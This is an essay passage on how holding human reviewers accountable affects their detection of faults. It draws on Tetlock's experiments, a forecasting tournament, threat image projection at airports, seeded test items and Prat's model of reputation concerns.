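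In a study that Lerusse (2024) recounts in *Issue prioritisation decisions by local politicians*, some readers learned before they saw the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict, others learned this only after reading it, and the rest never expected to justify anything. Early notice eliminated the primacy effect, while late notice had no effect.

People who knew in advance that they would have to justify their verdicts probably read the evidence differently. If accountability changed only what people were willing to say, it should also have worked on those who were told after reading the evidence, because both groups expected to defend their verdicts and had the same reason to report a safe one. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) also report in *Accountability* that accountability improved people's recall of the evidence, and it's hard to see how tactful reporting could do that.

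Telling people late that they must justify a judgment may be more useful at work than it was in the experiment. People who have only their memory of the evidence can't do much to correct a first impression, but a reviewer who learns on Friday that she must explain Monday's verdict can still reread the document. She may not reread it with an open mind, though.

A later experiment came closer to measuring whether people got the right answer. In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (1987), Tetlock and Kim showed participants how real people had answered 16 items on a personality test, and asked them to predict the same people's answers to 16 more. Participants who learned before seeing the first 16 answers that they would have to justify their predictions made more accurate ones than those who learned afterward or who stayed anonymous. Their confidence also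 matched their accuracy better. Caution alone might lead people to report less confidence, but it is unlikely to make their predictions more accurate.

### Conformity, self-criticism and bolstering

Tetlock's explanation is that people want to win the approval of those they answer to with as little mental effort as possible. Their response therefore depends on what they know about the audience and whether they have already taken a position.

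Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested this by asking 325 people for their views on affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and the death penalty. Some answered anonymously. The others expected to justify their views to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of this second group knew nothing about that person's politics, and the rest had heard that the person was consistently liberal or conservative.

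Half the participants wrote down their thoughts before rating each policy, and half rated the policies first. All the accountable participants knew about the conversation before doing either. The experiment therefore varied whether people had already committed themselves when they wrote down their thoughts, but it did not vary when they learned that they were accountable.

Two coders scored the thoughts from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity. Someone who wrote only that the death penalty is barbaric would score 1. Someone who also worried about letting terrible crimes go unpunished would score about 3, and a score of 5 required some explanation of how the two concerns fit together. When the coders disagreed, the researchers used the score from the coder who didn't know the hypotheses or which group each participant was in. Participants rated the policies on 7-point scales, scored so that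 higher numbers meant more liberal views.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, thoughts written after rating | Attitude, thoughts written first | Attitude, rating given first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

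People thought in the most complex way when they didn't know their audience's views and hadn't yet rated the policies. They couldn't tell which objections they would face, so they tried to prepare for all of them. Tetlock and colleagues call this preemptive self-criticism.

People who knew whether the person they expected to meet was liberal or conservative tended to shift towards that person's views, but their thinking wasn't much more complex than that of anonymous people. They shifted only if they had written down their thoughts first, which surprised the researchers, who had thought conformity might be almost automatic. People seem to have tried to see the issues as the other person would and partly persuaded themselves. When the researchers statistically controlled for how many liberal and conservative thoughts people had listed, the shift got smaller but didn't disappear, so some of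 it may have been for show.

Conformity among reviewers can be hard to spot, because a reviewer who knows that her boss likes a proposal may spend an hour thinking of reasons to approve it and sincerely believe them by the end. Other conformity doesn't last. Tetlock told Government Executive about "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience's view and return to their own once the audience has gone.

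Bolstering appeared when people had already rated the policies. Accountable people then thought in a simpler way than anonymous people, apparently because they were collecting reasons why they had been right. The difference was clear for liberal and unknown audiences but only borderline for conservative ones. Rating the policies didn't make anonymous people's thinking simpler, so neither commitment nor accountability was enough by itself to cause bolstering.

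Recording each reviewer's verdict before a discussion therefore carries the risk that reviewers who then have to defend what they wrote will stop looking for reasons to change it. One solution is to let reviewers finish reading before they record anything. They could also mark a first verdict as provisional, though it is only a guess that people defend provisional verdicts less.

The political questions had no correct answers, so the 1989 experiment can't show that self-criticism makes people more accurate. The gain was also modest, since even the most self-critical group averaged 2.05, well short of the score of 3 given for clearly recognising two sides of an issue. The participants were mostly liberal, which may have made them less willing to shift their stated views towards a conservative's than towards a liberal's.

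### What if the second reviewer knows what the first decided?

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that people are most likely to think hard and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also want accuracy, care about how people reached their judgments, know the subject reasonably well, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

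Suppose Tom has approved a contract and Beth is about to review it, knowing what he decided.

The timing seems easy to get right, since a manager can tell Beth before she opens the contract that she will have to explain her verdict. But Beth also learns before opening it that Tom approved it. His approval is the first evidence she has, and it could influence how she reads every clause, as the opening evidence did in the murder case. Accountability might weaken that influence, as it did for Tetlock's readers, but a colleague's conclusion may be harder to set aside than the few facts about a crime that those readers started with.

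Early notice also comes too late if Beth approved last month's draft, because she already has a decision to defend. If she finds a serious fault in an unchanged clause, it means she missed it the first time. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which people were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. An organisation that wants a revised contract checked carefully should probably give it to someone who hasn't already approved it.

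Whether having to justify her decision makes Beth think harder depends on whom she has to convince. If she answers to Tom, or to a manager who she thinks agrees with him, she can satisfy that person by approving the contract and repeating Tom's reasons. If she answers to someone in another department who hasn't taken a position, she doesn't know her audience's view, so she has a reason to look for objections both to approving the contract and to rejecting it.

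Hiding Tom's verdict would remove both problems. In Cymek and Manzey's 2022 experiments, second checkers put in less effort when they could see a colleague's verdicts, but not when they couldn't. If Beth needs to see his verdict, for instance because she is the final approver, she could write down her own findings first.

It can be hard to keep an audience's views unknown for long. A reviewer who explains her verdicts to the same manager every week will soon learn which explanations he likes. An organisation could rotate the people who hear the explanations, so that reviewers must prepare for different objections. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of a 1985 essay by Tetlock, mentions a related idea from the political scientist Alexander George. He proposed a structured debate between advocates from different parts of an organisation, in which the top leaders keep their own views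 to themselves.

Beth may also have to answer to several audiences who want different things. The sales department may want the contract signed today, while the legal department wants every clause checked. *Coping with accountability cross-pressures* (Green, Visser and Tetlock, 2000) studied how people respond to such conflicts, including by passing the buck, procrastinating and leaving the situation. Passing the buck is especially easy in a redundant check, because Beth can point out that Tom has already approved the contract.

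The audience also has to know enough to recognise a good explanation. If Beth's manager can't tell a careful legal argument from a confident bad one, Beth will do just as well by writing the bad one, which takes less time.

Finally, Beth has to believe that the person asking for her reasons is entitled to them. She will probably accept questions from a lawyer who must defend the contract in court. She may resent them if only second reviewers have to explain themselves, or if they come from a rival who has nothing to do with the contract. If she finds the demand insulting, she may give the shortest answer that will end the conversation. Explaining why the rule exists and applying it to Tom as well would take little effort.

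### When harder thinking makes a judgment worse

Even under good conditions, accountable people can think harder and reach worse conclusions. Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grades of a student called Robert, and told them that the average at their university was about 3.0. Some learned only how many hours a week Robert studied, either 3 or 31. Others also read irrelevant details, such as that he was cheerful, played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, and had never dated anyone for longer than two months. In a pretest, at least 80% of students had judged each detail useless for predicting grades.

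Half of the participants knew before reading that an interviewer would later ask how they had formed their impressions. The others answered anonymously. The table gives the average distance between the predictions and 3.0, so a larger number means a bolder prediction.

| What people knew about Robert | Anonymous | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant details | 0.32 | 0.11 |
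| Study hours and facts pointing the other way | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Study hours and facts pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Irrelevant details made everyone's predictions less extreme. Psychologists call this the dilution effect, because useless information weakens the influence of useful information. The details reduced the predictions' distance from the average by 45% among anonymous people and by 82% among accountable people. When the same participants judged how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser, the reductions were 38% for anonymous people and 82% for accountable people.

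Accountable people used more of the information they had, but they didn't get better at telling which of it was useful. Fear of making bold predictions doesn't fully explain their results. Their predictions were as bold as anyone's when they knew only Robert's study hours, and were the boldest when they read more facts that supported the same conclusion.

The thoughts participants wrote down show how hard some of them worked. One took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would presumably hurt his grades. Another decided a cheerful person must be superficial. A third reasoned that someone who played sport occasionally must have a lot of energy and would therefore do well.

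This could make detection worse. Suppose a college offers extra help to students whose predicted grade is below 2.75. Robert studies for 3 hours a week and probably needs the help. If his description includes the irrelevant details, an average anonymous reader would predict about 2.68 and offer him help, while an average accountable reader would predict about 2.89 and would not.

Tetlock and Boettger acknowledge that this may not be an error. People rarely mention irrelevant details in conversation, so participants could reasonably assume that the experimenters had included Robert's tennis for a reason. Accountable participants also expected to discuss their impressions with the researchers, and may have thought they were supposed to use all the information.

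Document reviewers have less reason to assume that everything in front of them is relevant. A company that wants to hide a bad loan in its accounts can surround it with pages of harmless detail about its offices and charity work. If accountable reviewers look for meaning in all of it, they may worry less about the loan. The same material could also distract two accountable reviewers, which would make them more likely to miss the same fault.

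Dilution should be less of a danger when a reviewer is looking for faults that are obvious once she reads the right line, such as a wrong date or a column that doesn't add up. Reading more of the document can then only help, apart from the time it takes. Dilution matters more when she has to combine many clues into one judgment, such as whether an invoice is forged. It might then help to tell her which clues predict forgery and ask her to assess those first.

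### Haste or lack of knowledge?

Accountability works best on mistakes that people could correct with what they already know. Readers of the murder case had the later evidence in front of them and only needed to take it as seriously as the earlier evidence. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability reduces a bias when the bias comes from too little effort or self-criticism and people need no special training to avoid it.

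Training matters when the right answer depends on a rule that people don't know. Suppose 1 invoice in 100 is fraudulent, and a suspiciously round total appears on 80% of fraudulent invoices and 10% of honest ones. Among 10,000 invoices, 80 fraudulent ones and 990 honest ones will have round totals, so an invoice with a round total has only about a 7% chance of being fraudulent. A reviewer who doesn't know how to combine these rates may conclude that the invoice is probably fraudulent.

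A reviewer who has never learned to account for how rare fraud is could think about this invoice for hours and still overestimate the chance that it is fraudulent. If she has to justify her answer, she may explain, correctly and persuasively, that round totals are common in fraud. A knowledgeable manager who read her justification could at least notice that she had left out how rare fraud is.

To get a rough idea of whether reviewers lack attention or skill, an organisation can return a page to a reviewer who missed a planted fault, tell her it contains one, and ask her to find it. If she finds it quickly, she probably missed it because she was rushing or inattentive, and more accountability might help. If she still can't see it, she needs training or a colleague who knows what to look for. The test is imperfect because knowing that a page contains a fault makes it easier to find, even for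 someone who was paying attention the first time.

Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, say that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. A manager who doesn't know why reviewers are missing faults can't tell which to expect.

### Do the conditions hold outside the laboratory?

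Studies in real organisations have had mixed results. Hall and colleagues found 57 empirical studies of accountability in organisations published since 1998, and concluded that its effects depend heavily on other factors. They also list harms that researchers had linked to accountability, including increased age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations. But most of this literature concerns job attitudes, decisions about people and other outcomes only distantly related to finding faults.

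Experiments are easier to interpret. Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) screened 6,559 records for a systematic review and included 211 studies containing 266 experiments, all published by the end of 2016. The experiments cover topics including negotiations, job interviews, police responses to riots and auditors' judgments about fraud. The outcomes differ so much that an average effect of accountability wouldn't help much in predicting whether a reviewer will catch more errors.

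Some experiments in public administration test the laboratory conditions better, because their participants make such decisions for a living. Lerusse surveyed 1,291 elected local politicians in Belgium. Each read a mixed evaluation of a municipality's primary schools and rated from 0 to 100 how necessary it was to prioritize improving them. The order of the good and bad results varied, and some politicians had to justify their answer.

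The politicians who had to justify their answers paid more attention to the evidence, but this didn't affect their priorities. The order of the results made no difference either. Because there was no primacy effect, the study couldn't test whether justification removes it among politicians. Lerusse notes that the effect is more common in long and complex tasks, so the evaluation may have been too short to produce it.

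Two earlier studies that Lerusse cites are less encouraging. Belardinelli and colleagues found that having to justify a judgment didn't improve public managers' assessments of performance. Christensen and Moynihan found that it increased politicians' attention to the evidence by 21%, but also made them more likely to reason towards the conclusion they already favoured.

These results don't necessarily contradict the laboratory conditions. Politicians often have well-known positions on public services and a good idea of what their voters and parties think, so they may be in the situation that produced bolstering and conformity in 1989. But if researchers only point this out after accountability has failed, the theory can explain any result. Researchers could test it more fairly by measuring people's commitments first, predicting who will become more self-critical and who more defensive, and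 then checking the predictions.

Having to justify their judgments should be more likely to help many reviewers than politicians. Someone who checks drug doses probably has no public position on the next prescription, and there is a correct answer. She meets the condition about prior commitments unless she has already checked the same prescription or has a reason to protect the colleague who wrote it. She meets the condition about her audience only if she doesn't know what the person asking for her reasons wants to hear.

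## Should reviewers answer for how they checked or for what they missed?

A manager can judge reviewers on how they reached a decision, which is called process accountability, or on whether the decision proved right, which is called outcome accountability. For a nurse who double-checks doses, the manager could ask whether she calculated each dose herself before looking at her colleague's answer, or count the wrong doses she let through.

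### The older case for judging the process

Experimental psychologists have mostly favoured process accountability. In 1996, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates asked people to judge others' attitudes. According to *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014), those who answered for their process gave better-calibrated probabilities, so things they called 70% likely were true closer to 70% of the time. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, because it adds pressure without telling anyone how to succeed.

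Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared six ways of getting people to cut their losses. Participants made an investment, heard that it was going badly, and then decided how much more money to put in. The researchers told some participants to expect an evaluation of how well they made their decisions (process accountability), and others of how their initial investment had turned out (outcome accountability). Pala, Vriens and Vennix, in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, report that process accountability reduced further investment while outcome accountability increased it.

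Simonson and Staw's outcome group answered for a decision they had already made, so putting in more money was a way to rescue it. A reviewer who approved last month's draft is in a similar position, but one who hears today that she will answer for faults in next month's documents has no decision to rescue yet. The result is therefore a better argument against judging reviewers on their past approvals than against scoring how many faults they find from now on.

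The result may also be wrong. Other researchers later copied the materials and procedure as closely as they could and found no effect of either kind of accountability. A second attempt with more participants and a stronger instruction also found none. Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023), in *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, found no effect of either kind in two experiments on people's irrational tendency to avoid losses. Another study reached the conclusion stated in its title, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*.

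*Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique*, by Moser, Wolff and Soucek, reports a more favourable result. It analyses data from 76 students who played managers mentoring a trainee called Max Mayer. Over eight stages, the students received mostly bad reports about him, and at each stage they could read more or decide whether to keep him. Some expected to explain their decision process to a committee of experts. This process accountability made them more willing to give up on Mayer, especially in the later stages, but its effect on how even-handedly they looked for information faded with time. That is a little worrying for reviewers, who have to keep searching even-handedly for years.

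The benefit of process accountability also depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people combined several clues into one judgment. Process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability in simple tasks, but not in more complex ones, where the meaning of one clue depended on the others. Checking a dose against a chart is closer to the simple tasks, while deciding whether an invoice is forged is closer to the complex ones.

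Patil and colleagues point out two further weaknesses in the laboratory evidence. Participants who answered for their process usually didn't know what the evaluator considered a good process, so they had to think broadly. Employees usually have a checklist, and they can satisfy the evaluator by following it even when it's a poor one. Participants in the process groups also tended to be interviewed about their reasoning, which may have made them feel respected, while those in the outcome groups often got only a comparison with a statistical model, or a bonus. Some of the apparent benefit of process accountability could therefore come from better treatment.

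### A ten-month forecasting tournament

A much longer experiment supported holding people accountable for outcomes. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, used a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. From August 2014 to June 2015, volunteers forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They could answer up to 137 questions and update their forecasts until each question closed.

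Chang and colleagues gave all 1,850 people in the main experiment the same forecasting training, which included advice such as starting from how often similar events had happened before. They then randomly assigned participants to answer for their accuracy, their process, or both equally. Some participants worked alone and others in teams.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened. Someone who gives 75% to the answer that proves right and 25% to the other scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 2, and giving 50% to each answer scores 0.5. The table shows the scores for each group's average forecast, along with the probability that a forecaster would have to assign to the right answer on every yes-or-no question to get the same score.

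| Forecasters answered for | Brier score | Equivalent probability on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 63% |
| Both | 0.297 | 61% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |

Forecasters who answered for accuracy did modestly better than those who answered for process, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Individuals in the two groups did about equally well on questions that appeared early in the season, but the accuracy group pulled ahead on later ones. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that people who had to get the answer right experimented more and learned what worked. Among individuals, those who answered for both did about as well as those who answered only for accuracy.

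More people dropped out of the process group than the accuracy group. Among those who worked alone, 78% of the process group and 86% of the accuracy group stayed to the end. This might have affected the comparison, though it's hard to say in which direction.

Chang and colleagues also compared forecasters who weren't accountable for anything with a separate group that answered for accuracy. The unaccountable forecasters' average forecast scored 0.411, far worse than the other group's 0.282. Training probably doesn't explain the gap, since it made no significant difference among forecasters who answered for accuracy in the main experiment. But the unaccountable forecasters received no feedback, so the other group's regular feedback might have produced much of the gap without any feeling of accountability. Chang and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of whether they assigned people to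 this comparison at random.

### Good habits that didn't pay when rewarded

The process scores show how hard it is to reward good work by measuring how people do it. Half of each score came from four counts: how often a forecaster updated her forecasts, and how many links she put in her explanations, news stories she clicked on, and longer comments she wrote. Chang and colleagues chose these counts because they had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years. The other half came from fellow forecasters, who rated how useful each explanation was and how well it applied the training. An average of about 11 forecasters rated each explanation.

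In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the recommended practices were more accurate. Yet the process group, which had the strongest reason to use them, produced the worst forecasts. Good forecasters may click on more news stories because they are curious, and rewarding everyone for clicking doesn't make everyone curious. Similarly, if a hospital finds that its best reviewers open the most scans, it shouldn't expect to make the others as good by rewarding them for opening more.

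Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one version of process accountability, and that better guidelines or more detailed feedback might have closed the gap. But their guidelines had more evidence behind them than most workplace checklists.

Process accountability did help people share what they knew. Forecasters could change their own forecasts after reading other people's explanations. They did so after 10.6% of readings when the writer was accountable for process, 9.9% when the writer was accountable for both process and accuracy, and 8.2% when the writer was accountable only for accuracy. About 85% of these changes made the reader more accurate, whichever group the writer was in. A thousand readings therefore led to about 90 improved forecasts when writers were accountable for process and about 70 when they were accountable only for accuracy.

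Having to explain how they reached their findings could help two reviewers who write separate reports before they talk. Each can then more easily see which parts of the document the other examined and where the other's reasoning went wrong.

### Why searching for rare faults is different

Every question in the tournament eventually had a known answer, and forecasters held accountable for accuracy received a new score about three times a month. The score depended on how confident a forecaster had been, so even those who were right learned something from it.

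A reviewer learns much less from her results than a forecaster does. Suppose she checks 200 documents a month, and 1 in 500 contains a serious fault. She can expect about four faulty documents in ten months, and none at all in about two months out of three. A forecaster could receive some 30 scores in the same ten months. The reviewer would hear about the faults she missed only if someone else found them.

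The other 1,996 documents can show whether she raises false alarms, but not whether she would have spotted a fault. The tournament's lesson that people learn from outcomes therefore doesn't apply to her unless someone supplies more outcomes. Chang and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold where people have fewer chances to learn from feedback.

Judging how reviewers checked is much easier when the check includes a visible step that would reveal the fault. If adding up a column always exposes a wrong total, a manager who can see the reviewer's own sum knows that she did the check, without waiting for an error. Reading a contract carefully leaves no such evidence, because people can look at something without taking it in, as the robot's partners did in the circuit-board experiment.

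### How long a fair score takes

Suppose the reviewer's manager wants to know whether she finds 90% of faults or only 70%. He accepts a 5% risk of wrongly doubting a reviewer who finds 90%, and wants an 80% chance of noticing one who finds 70%. The usual normal approximation gives the number of faults he needs:

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.7)]² ≈ 19.3

He therefore needs about 20 faults. At 0.4 a month, that takes 50 months, or just over four years. By then she may have changed jobs, and her detection rate from four years ago is weak evidence of how she works today.

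Now suppose he places four test items with known faults among the real documents each month. Including the real faults, she would then meet 4.4 faults a month and reach 20 in about four and a half months. The tests would add only 2% to her workload.

With 20 faults, a sensible rule would be to question anyone who misses five or more. By exact calculation, a reviewer who finds 90% of faults would break this rule about 4% of the time. One who finds 70% would break it 76% of the time, so about a quarter of these weaker reviewers would not be questioned. In a department with 50 good reviewers, about two would be questioned in each round by chance, so anyone with a bad score should be tested again before being punished.

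If the manager only needs to know how well his department does as a whole, he can find out faster without planting faults. Ten reviewers who each check 200 different documents a month see four real faults a month between them, so they reach 20 in five months. He can then judge whether a new form of accountability has helped the group, though he can't identify the weak reviewer.

Seeded items also affect the detection rate they are used to measure. They would raise the share of faulty documents from 0.2% to about 2%, and people tend to find targets more easily when they see them more often. This improvement is welcome, but a 90% detection rate measured during the tests may not last after the manager stops them.

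### Testing airport screeners with fake threats

Airports have used seeded test items for decades. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener has a limited time to flag it. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, describe the messages a screener sees after finding a projected threat, missing one, or raising an alarm when the machine hasn't projected anything.

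The machine records her hit rate, the share of projected threats that she finds. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) explains that at many airports under European Union rules, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum must train further and pass a test before returning to work. Each screener therefore answers for her own outcomes and, unlike the document reviewer, learns them within moments.

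Missing the fake bomb also does no harm, because it exists only on the screen. Planted errors would be more dangerous in other workplaces. A company that plants an error in a contract has to be certain of removing it before anyone signs, and a hospital would need an even more reliable safeguard before it planted a wrong dose.

A screener's hit rate is reliable only when it is based on many images. The average at one European airport was 88%. A screener whose true rate is 88% will usually score between 79% and 97% on 50 test images, and between 85% and 91% on 400. Hofer and Schwaninger recommended combining data before using them to assess individuals.

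Screeners can also recognise some of the tests. In the 2022 study, 51 professional screeners rated 600 test images from their own airport and considered 34% unrealistic in at least one way. In some, a bomb seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe or to float at an odd angle beside neatly packed belongings. Others looked technically fine but showed something no terrorist would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners considered 65% of the images unrealistic when the machine projected the threat onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it projected the threat onto a bag.

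A screener who learns to look for floating objects could score well without getting better at finding bombs. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested how much this matters by giving the same images to 83 other screeners in a simulated task. Threats at an odd angle were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not. They estimated that without the odd angles, screeners at that airport would miss 12.8% of test threats instead of 11.7%.

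A gap of 1.1 points is small, but it is an average, and some screeners may rely on these clues more than others. Suppose a weak screener finds 70% of realistic threats and recognises every image that her colleagues rated unrealistic. She would score 80%, below the airport's average but perhaps high enough to avoid further training. Projecting more threats onto bags and fewer onto trays would make it harder to avoid training by recognising unrealistic images.

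Familiar threats could cause a similar problem. Each projected threat in the sample had appeared an average of 376 times in a year across the airport. A screener who sees the same gun every few weeks may remember it, which makes her score a weaker measure of whether she would find a gun she has never seen. Seeded errors in documents would need to be replaced regularly for the same reason.

### Finding more faults by flagging everything

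A hit rate has another weakness, because a reviewer can raise it by flagging more items. In signal detection theory, her sensitivity is her ability to tell faulty items from sound ones, and her criterion is how much evidence she needs before she flags one. In the standard version of the theory, a reviewer who finds 70% of faults and flags 7% of sound items could raise her hit rate to 90% just by lowering her criterion, but she would then flag about 24% of sound items. If she checks 200 sound items a month, she would raise about 47 false alarms instead of 14, and she would be no better at telling faulty items from sound ones.

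Tetlock and Mellers make the same point in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* about intelligence analysts who judge which countries are developing nuclear weapons. Equally skilled analysts can make very different mistakes, depending on which mistakes they think their bosses will forgive. When analysts already predict nearly as well as anyone could, holding them more accountable for outcomes may only exchange one kind of error for another.

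Accepting more false alarms in order to miss less is sometimes worthwhile, for instance when a false alarm takes two minutes to clear and a missed bomb destroys a plane. But a manager who sees only the hit rate will think his reviewers have become more perceptive, when they are only flagging more items.

Reviewers can also improve their scores by choosing what to review. Tetlock and Mellers warn that managers of analysts could raise accuracy scores by taking on more easy predictions. They compare this with H. J. Heinz, where division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, so they changed the timing of shipments to produce steady growth. Reviewers who can pick their own documents might leave the difficult ones to colleagues, so an organisation that compares reviewers' scores should assign documents at random.

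### When luck decides who gets the blame

Most organisations judge reviewers on the real faults that come to light, rather than planting faults to test them. This encourages outcome bias, or judging a decision by its result even when the person who made it couldn't have foreseen or controlled that result.

Suppose Nadia finds 90% of faults and Paul finds 70%, and each meets about five faults a year. Nadia has a 41% chance of missing at least one, and Paul has a 17% chance of finding all five. There is about a 10% chance that Paul misses fewer than Nadia and a 24% chance that they miss the same number. So in roughly one year out of three, a manager who counts their misses won't see that Nadia is better, and might give Paul the bonus.

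The harm a missed fault causes also depends on luck. Nadia and Paul could each overlook the same faulty clause, but only Nadia's customer goes to court. Their checking was equally poor, and the manager can't tell from the damage which of them is more likely to miss the next fault.

Outcome bias can also discourage reviewers from following up a suspicion. In 2016 experiments on auditors' scepticism by Brazel and colleagues, evaluators gave lower ratings to auditors who investigated with good reason but found no misstatement than to those who found one, even though both had behaved in the same way. An auditor who expects this has a reason to ignore an odd figure that probably has an innocent explanation.

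Most suspicions turn out to be unfounded when faults are rare. If 1 in 10 odd figures hides a misstatement, an auditor who investigates all of them will find nothing nine times out of ten. Her firm should still want her to keep investigating if the investigations cost less than the misstatements they uncover. But if it rates each investigation by its result, it will mark her down for nine out of every ten good decisions.

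Process accountability is meant to prevent this, but it works only if evaluators ignore the result. Someone who knows that a contract ended in court will probably read the reviewer's notes less kindly. The organisation could have a colleague assess the notes before anyone knows how the contract turned out. If the outcome is already known, it could mix the notes with some from contracts that caused no trouble and hide which is which. The colleague would then have to judge whether the reviewer had examined the right clauses and followed up her doubts.

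### Answering for both

An organisation can hold reviewers accountable for outcomes when it has enough outcomes to judge them by, and for process when it doesn't. It could score reviewers on seeded items over several months, counting false alarms as well as misses. When a real fault gets through, it could ask how the reviewer checked that document, without treating one miss as proof of carelessness.

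The tournament offers some support for holding people accountable for both process and accuracy. People who answered for both were about as accurate individually as those who answered only for accuracy, and their explanations persuaded readers almost as often as those of the process group. Tetlock and Mellers describe a similar combination in finance, where traders can profit from good results only if they stay within the firm's risk limits, and can lose their jobs for breaking those limits even if they make a lot of money. A laboratory could reward inspectors for the seeded faults they find, but only if they record their verdicts before seeing a colleague's.

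Chang and colleagues gave accuracy and process equal weight throughout, so their experiment can't show whether another balance would work better. The right balance probably depends on how often faults occur. A team that sees 20 real faults a week can answer largely for its results, but an inspector who may never see a cracked reactor vessel in her career has to answer mostly for how she inspects and whether she finds cracks planted to test her.

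## When does accountability produce defensive box-ticking?

An inspector who is held accountable for how she inspects a vessel can follow every step in the manual without looking closely. If someone later finds a crack, her completed forms will protect her. This is defensive box-ticking, which means completing the visible steps of a check to avoid blame without doing the search that should go with them.

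Reviewers can also protect themselves by giving the answer people expect from a competent reviewer, or by flagging anything that looks slightly doubtful. All three habits make a reviewer harder to blame but no better at telling faulty items from sound ones.

### Giving the answer a good reviewer would give

In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) showed how concern for reputation can make people ignore what they know. In the model, an expert who wants only to look able makes a decision, and her boss judges her ability from whatever he can observe. Prat asked whether the boss should see the decision itself or only whether it turned out right.

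His worked example is abstract, but it fits a reviewer who decides whether suspicious invoices are forged. Suppose half the invoices are forged and half the reviewers are skilled. A skilled reviewer always recognises a forgery, but her impression of a genuine invoice is right only half the time. An unskilled reviewer's impression is right only half the time for either kind of invoice. Nobody, including the reviewers themselves, knows who is skilled.

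Suppose a reviewer reports her honest opinion, and her manager later learns both her verdict and the truth about the invoice. The table shows the probability he should then assign to her being skilled.

| Her verdict | If the invoice was forged | If the invoice was genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 67% | 50% |
| Approved | 0% | 50% |

Flagging an invoice never makes a reviewer look worse than approving it, and it makes her look much better if the invoice was forged. She will therefore flag it even if she privately thinks it is genuine. If everyone flags everything, they are right half the time, and the manager still can't tell who is skilled. Reviewers could also all end up approving everything, if people would think badly of anyone who flagged an invoice. Either way, the verdicts no longer reflect what the reviewers think.

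If the manager learns only whether the reviewer was right, he should put her chance of being skilled at 60% if she was right and 33% if she was wrong. (Prat gives the second figure as 40%, but the average of the two, weighted by how often she is right or wrong, has to equal the manager's initial 50%, which requires 33%.) The best way to look skilled is then to be right, so she reports what she really thinks and is right 62.5% of the time. A real manager could do something similar by looking at each reviewer's accuracy score but not her individual verdicts.

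If skilled reviewers also wrongly suspect no more than a quarter of genuine invoices, reviewers can go on reporting honestly even when the manager sees every verdict. He then learns more about their ability than he would from a score. Seeing the verdicts becomes harmful when one verdict is a much stronger sign of skill than the other.

In the model, only the fear of being proved wrong keeps people from conforming. If outcomes rarely come to light, people are more tempted to give the expected answer. This is a risk for reviewers whose verdicts are visible at once but whose misses may stay hidden for years. Prat suggests that decisions shouldn't become public before their consequences do. An organisation could follow this advice by sealing its log of verdicts until it knows which items were faulty.

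The log may be hard to keep sealed because, once reviewers have given honest verdicts, their manager can learn more about the reviewers by opening it. He has most to learn in the cases where they would stop being honest if they expected him to look. Having someone outside the department hold the log would be safer.

The model assumes that reviewers form their impressions without effort, so it can't show whether a visible verdict makes people read more carefully. The evidence for the model is also indirect. Prat cites a 1992 study in which American pension funds performed worse than mutual funds, even though professional investors monitored the pension funds closely and discussed strategy with their managers. But the two kinds of fund may differ in many other ways. The Federal Reserve's newer members also fit the model, since they used less dissenting language after they learned that the public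 would read their transcripts.

### When departments expect different answers

The answer people think is expected of them depends on who is listening. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, tested this on employees of several advertising agencies. In a simulated meeting, they gave their private opinions of 12 advertisements, then saw research data and predicted how much consumers would like each one. Brown varied how informative the research was and how much people expected to have to answer for their predictions.

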